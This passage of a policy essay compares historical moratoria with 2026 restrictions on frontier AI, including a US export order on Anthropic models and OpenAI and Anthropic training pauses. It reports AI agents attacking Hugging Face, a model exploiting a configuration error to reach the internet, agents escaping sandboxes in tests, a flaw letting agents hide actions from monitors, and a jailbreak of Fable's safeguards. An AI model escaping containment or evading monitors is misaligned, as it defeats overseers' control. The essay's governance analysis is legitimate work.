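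| California's nuclear ban | Yes | The Energy Commission, or the legislature by repeal | The federal government | Still in force after 50 years |
| Wisconsin's nuclear ban | Yes | The legislature, by repeal | The federal government | Repealed after 33 years |

Continued research was not enough to end a restriction. Scientists could count whales and study nuclear waste for decades, and the bans remained. But research made it possible for evidence to end a restriction, and the DNA guidelines are the only clear example among these cases. It also helped that the danger turned out to be much smaller than people had feared, which no designer can arrange. If K-12 had made the mice seriously ill, the same procedure would presumably have tightened the rules.

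It helped that NIH could act on the evidence without asking Congress. The drawback was that people who wanted to do the experiments had a large say in judging their safety. NIH partly addressed this in December 1978 by adding 14 members to its advisory committee, six of whom were not biologists. An AI company's researchers would have the same conflict of interest if they certified its models as safe, and much more money would depend on their decision.

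Legislatures are slower, but they can drop a condition that nobody has met, which a scientific committee usually can't do. Congress did so in 1954, and Wisconsin in 2016. A bad exit criterion is therefore less permanent than it looks. Even a good one gives only limited protection, because a future legislature can lift a restriction on AI while the original danger remains.

The biologists could produce the missing evidence themselves, but power companies could not open a repository, and whalers could not create an inspection system without the agreement of governments that wanted whaling to stop. The same obstacle kept the appointed authorities in Bosnia and Puerto Rico in place.

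Changes in values could prolong a restriction or help end it. Whaling became less acceptable while the scientists were working on the method for setting catch limits. Worry about climate change made nuclear power more acceptable to some of its former opponents. Gene splicing gained supporters after researchers first got bacteria to make human insulin in 1978. The longer a restriction lasts, the more time people have to find new reasons to keep or end it. If it takes 20 years to show that advanced AI is safe, the public may by then care more about unemployment, or about a disease that AI could cure, than about the danger that prompted the ban.

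### Whether an AI ban would stop the evidence needed to lift it

How much anyone could learn during an AI ban depends on what the ban forbids. A ban on releasing a model would leave its developer free to study it. A limit on the computation used in training would still allow experiments on existing models, such as testing whether a monitor catches sabotage. A general ban on AI research would also stop much of the safety work, because people who look for ways to control models have to run them, modify them and sometimes train new ones.

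The hardest case is a danger that appears only in models above the limit, because researchers must build such a model to study it. The biologists faced a similar problem with the mouse virus and solved it by doing the dangerous experiment in their most secure laboratory. An AI restriction could similarly exempt a few tightly guarded projects, perhaps inside the monitored project that Scher and colleagues hope to see.

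This would probably work less well for AI. Containment is less dependable, since the attack on Hugging Face began during a test. A capable model might also detect that it is in an experiment and behave differently, which a bacterium can't do. And most biologists worked with one strain, whereas each new frontier model differs in part from earlier ones.

Biologists could also run many more experiments. If laboratories carry out 3,000 gene-splicing experiments, each with the same independent risk, and nobody is harmed, they can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 0.1% per experiment. If companies build ten frontier models without a catastrophe, they can be equally confident only that the risk is below about 26% per model. (The numbers of experiments and models are illustrative, and the assumption of equal risk is clearly wrong for AI.) Years without a catastrophe will therefore never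 provide much reassurance about AI. Researchers would need to understand how the models work, or find warning signs that appear well before a disaster.

A badly worded ban could also block research meant to make AI safe. Safety researchers sometimes train a small model to deceive people so that they can test ways of detecting deception, much as virologists enhance a microbe to study it. The bill from Sanders and Casar would ban models that try to deceive people. Unless it exempted such experiments, it would stop some of the work most relevant to lifting its restrictions. The tuberculosis projects suggest that officials interpreting a broad definition may halt research before deciding what to exempt.

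Exemptions can be abused too. The whaling convention lets countries kill whales for scientific research, and Japan used this provision to kill thousands after the moratorium began, then sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify for the exemption. An AI company could similarly call the training of its next product a safety experiment. Regulators could discourage this by approving the experiment's design in advance, requiring the company to publish the safety results, and barring it from selling the model or using it to build another one.

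## Temporary restrictions on AI so far

Since 2020, legislatures have temporarily banned some uses of facial recognition, Italy has blocked a chatbot, and the US government has forced two frontier models off the market. In 2026, AI companies began pausing their own training. The restrictions on chatbots and frontier models mostly ended within weeks, while the facial recognition bans lasted years and had quite different outcomes.

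### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend software against attack. Three days later Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence to export or transfer either model, or to give any foreign person access to it, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

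The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a specific frontier model.

The letter didn't explain the danger in any detail, and at first the government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence. The concern came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If so, the order removed an ability that anyone could get elsewhere. Anthropic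 had an obvious interest in saying this, but it named the models, so other researchers could check. The government never published its reasoning, but it may have feared that a skilled attacker could take the method further.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The government explained so little that outsiders had no good way to tell whether the security concern was a pretext.

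### A legal theory that escaped review

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can send to tell a single company that it needs a licence. According to Lawfare, such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation a new regulation would require. Just Security reports that the department had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The public learned what this letter contained only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

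The department relied on two legal grounds. One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the second ground fits badly, because the order covered foreigners from every country and the department did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

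A more basic problem is that using a model may not count as exporting it. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of software was not an export. Mayer Brown adds that a bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

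The government's best reply is probably that rivals can train their own models on Fable's answers (distillation), so access gives away part of the technology. But Harvard Law Review notes that the department doesn't count it as an export to give a foreigner in the United States a compiled program, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct its source code. It is hard to see why the risk of laborious copying should count for models but not for ordinary software.

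On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. The department lifted the controls a week later, which presumably left the judge with little to decide. The government therefore ended the restriction without giving up its claim to the power behind it. Higgs worried that courts would approve emergency measures that later governments could cite. In this case, the restriction may have ended too soon for a court to reject it.

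### How the controls came off

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos again, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Bove, the partners were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable remained unavailable, so Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. That makes sense if the department trusted its vetting of customers more than it trusted Anthropic's safeguards.

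Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says that in more than 99% of cases it stops the method Amazon reported, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable's users see a notice and an older model answers instead. The department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

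The order restricted who could use the models, but the new classifier restricts what Fable will do for any user. Foreign users regained access to Fable without a nationality check. When the controls ended, it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the department, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. In a post quoted by CNA, Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, although no federal law required a company to get approval before releasing a model.

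The order probably ended quickly because Anthropic could fix the reported problem by itself, whereas Bosnia and Puerto Rico need rival politicians or creditors to agree. The government also had a reason to settle, since federal agencies were among the first users to get Mythos back.

### What the order left behind

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the promises in Lutnick's final letter, which Reuters saw. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or if circumstances changed, and the second ground is so broad that it hardly limits the department.

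Anthropic published a longer list of commitments:

- Officials get early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that come with them.
- The company tells the government about serious ways around its safeguards, and shares its reports on attackers before publishing them.
- It sets up teams for joint research with the government and provides a significant amount of computing power.
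- It helps to develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

None of these has an end date. Some of them would probably have come about without the order, because Anthropic had been testing models with the government before release for nearly two years. On 2 June President Trump had also signed an executive order that invited developers to show their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners received them. The main change is that a company will find it harder to refuse a voluntary request now that the government has already switched off its product once.

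What remains of the regime may well outlast Fable, since it covers future models. The burdensome part ended, and the department had apparently not reimposed it by December. But the threat of reimposing it can affect a company even if nobody carries it out. Bove noted that Anthropic faced this threat while planning to sell shares to the public.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The government had requested this limit but had not ordered it. OpenAI called it a "short-term step" and expected wider availability within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had no objection to extensive safety testing, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in September, so the limit on GPT-5.6 soon stopped mattering much. The limit is still a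 worse precedent than the Anthropic order in one way, because a customer left off OpenAI's list could complain only about a company's decision, while Legion LegalTech had an order to challenge in court.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy had restricted ChatGPT three years earlier. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a bug exposed some users' data, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing personal data from people in Italy. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check that users were old enough. OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT in Italy.

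On 11 April the authority gave OpenAI until the end of the month to publish a clearer notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask users their age. The company had until September to build an age-verification system. ChatGPT came back on 28 April, after about four weeks.

The authority published both its reasons and its demands, so anybody could follow the process. The June 2026 order included neither. The Italian block ended before the authority had settled the hardest question, whether OpenAI could lawfully train a model on personal data collected from the internet. The authority continued its investigation and in December 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million, a penalty the company challenged in court. The case left behind new notices and a legal dispute that lasted far longer than the block, though ChatGPT has remained available in Italy.

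### Three bans on facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a face on camera with a database of known faces. Around 2020, several legislatures temporarily banned some uses of it because it made more mistakes with some groups than others and could let governments track anyone in public.

California barred police from using facial recognition with body cameras from January 2020. The ban was to expire after three years, though earlier versions of the bill would have made it last longer. In 2022 a bill to remove the expiry date failed in the state Senate, and the ban lapsed on 1 January 2023. A later bill to restore it had failed by the end of 2024. Some Californian cities, such as San Francisco, have their own limits on police use of facial recognition.

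The lapse made little difference at first. Axon, the largest American maker of body cameras, had decided in 2019 not to put face matching on them, partly on the advice of its ethics board. Axon began a trial of face matching with police in Edmonton, Canada, in December 2025, almost three years after California's ban, which was meant to stop such products, ran out. A pause on AI training with a fixed end date could similarly expire before anyone builds the model it was meant to prevent.

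In January 2020 a school district in Lockport, near Buffalo, switched on a facial recognition system meant to spot dangerous intruders. That December New York State suspended the use of facial recognition and other biometric technology in all schools. The suspension would last until July 2022 or until the state's education commissioner authorised the technology after an official study, whichever came later.

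The study did not appear until August 2023. It found that the risks of facial recognition might outweigh the benefits, because the technology was less accurate for children, women and people of colour, and there was little evidence that it had ever prevented violence. One analysis found that 70% of school shooters between 1980 and 2019 were current students, whom a system looking for intruders would probably let in. In September 2023 the commissioner replaced the temporary measure with a permanent ban on facial recognition in schools and let each district decide whether to use other biometric tools, such as fingerprint readers. A moratorium is meant to make roughly this kind of outcome possible.

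Italy suspended facial recognition cameras in public places in December 2021, with exceptions for prosecutors and for police who had the data protection authority's approval. The suspension was to last until parliament passed a law on the subject, or until the end of 2023 at the latest. Parliament had not passed one as the deadline approached, so it extended the suspension to the end of 2025. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has also banned police from most live use of the technology in public, with exceptions for serious cases such as a search for a kidnapped child. Italy could therefore let its suspension lapse without leaving police use unregulated.

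The three bans fit the earlier evidence about defaults. In California, supporters needed a new vote to keep the ban and lost. In New York, the ban would have continued even if the commissioner had done nothing. In Italy, the government's majority could move the ban's end date whenever it approached. But the bans also covered different things, and protecting schoolchildren wins support more easily than restricting police, so the default doesn't fully explain the outcomes.

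### OpenAI's two pauses

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It let each kind of work resume once it judged that work secure. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success.) OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold while researchers looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs.

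OpenAI described some of what it changed in the meantime. Its systems now monitor tool use in training and testing for all its stronger models and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the alarm concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to stop the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. An auditor could verify these changes. But the company gave no measure of how much evidence of alignment would be enough, and it decided for itself when it had enough.

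OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The second incident was much smaller and OpenAI contained it, but the August safeguards still seem to have been inadequate.

The second pause has also ended. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed what the agents found and barred internet access during training. It says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out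 other ways to escape.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and the safety group Redwood Research had just published weaknesses they found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

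OpenAI decided when each pause began and ended, and outsiders learned of the second restart after it happened. The company had an incentive to resume early. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it didn't know whether its rivals were following comparable standards.

### Anthropic's delays and its dropped pledge

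Nolan (2026) reported at the start of September, in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that Anthropic had also paused some of its training for several weeks over the summer because of concern about rogue agents. The pause covered the riskier environments in which its models practise tasks.

Anthropic's later delay was a precaution. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January 2027. He said this was mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The Straits Times reports that it has also held back the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release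 of new ones.

The delay therefore has a date when the company must look at the evidence again, and a condition that allows it to wait longer. Anthropic hasn't said what would satisfy that condition. The 14-day wait before a new model can help build its successors is easier to check in principle because its length is fixed, though Amodei says the company may extend it.

Anthropic's safety policy of September 2023 contained a more general rule, which committed the company to stop training or releasing more capable models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026, and under the new policy it would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that a careful developer stopping alone would help nobody if less careful ones carried on, which is the competition premise in the case for government restrictions.

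As far as is publicly known, the old pledge never caused a pause in the two years and five months it was in force. The pauses and delays all came after Anthropic dropped it. Perhaps the summer's incidents mattered more than the pledge because they gave companies a specific problem to fix. But the history also shows that a company's promise does little to bind it. Anthropic dropped the pledge before keeping it had required much sacrifice, and it could drop the 14-day wait just as easily.

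### The record in one place

| Restriction | Who decided | Exit rule | Length | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 controls | US Commerce Department | None announced | 18 days | Lifted, with commitments and a threat to return |
| GPT-5.6 preview | OpenAI, at the government's request | None published | Weeks, on OpenAI's forecast | Overtaken by a stronger model |
| Italy's ChatGPT block | Data protection authority | Published list of demands | About 4 weeks | Lifted, with a fine later |
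| California's body-camera ban | Legislature | Fixed date | 3 years | Lapsed |
| New York's school moratorium | Legislature, then education commissioner | Study and authorisation | 2 years 9 months | Permanent ban on facial recognition only |
| Italy's facial recognition moratorium | Parliament | New law or fixed date | More than 2 years | Extended past its first end date |
| OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI | Its own judgement | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Ended |
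| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | Its own judgement | 11 days | Ended, with internet access barred |
| Anthropic's paused training environments | Anthropic | Its own judgement | Several weeks | Apparently ended |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic | January, if satisfied with progress | At least 6 weeks | Still running |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Fixed for each model | No end date | In force |
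| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Anthropic | Adequate safeguards | 2 years 5 months | Dropped |

### How much so short a record can show

Five restrictions on chatbots or frontier models have ended on dates that outsiders can establish at least roughly: the June order, Italy's ChatGPT block, OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's paused environments. These five endings are weak evidence about the risk that a restriction becomes permanent. If each had independently had a 15% chance of never ending, the limit used in the main example earlier, there would still have been a 44% chance that all five ended. It would take 19 endings in a row to make a risk that high implausible at the usual 95% standard, and about 200 for the stricter limit of 1.5%.

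The sample is also biased towards short restrictions. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so no restriction on it or its successors could have lasted more than about four years by now. If a government imposed ten restrictions in 2026, five lasting a month and five lasting 20 years, a count of completed cases at the end of the year would include only the five short ones. The facial recognition bans began earlier, and two of those three continued past their original end dates.

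The five restrictions that ended were also easier to end than most of the proposed regimes would be. Each applied to a single company, which could fix a specific fault or strengthen its security within weeks, whereas no single company could meet the condition for ending a long pause on the whole industry. None depended on researchers learning how to align superintelligence or on a new institution opening. The companies that paused voluntarily wanted to resume, and Commerce gained nothing obvious from keeping Fable off the market.

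The record of companies' own pauses supports the worry that they will end too soon more than the worry that they will last too long. OpenAI needed a second pause within a month of restarting its largest run. One company over one summer is very little evidence, but companies also have incentives to end pauses early.

Anthropic's delay will be a more informative case because it has a published review date, in January. None of the companies' earlier pauses had one, so this will be the first time outsiders can see whether a leading developer extends a delay when its review date arrives. If Anthropic is not satisfied with its safety work by then, it will have to choose between delaying further and protecting its competitive position. It also now has public shareholders, whose shares fell below their initial price within weeks of the November listing.
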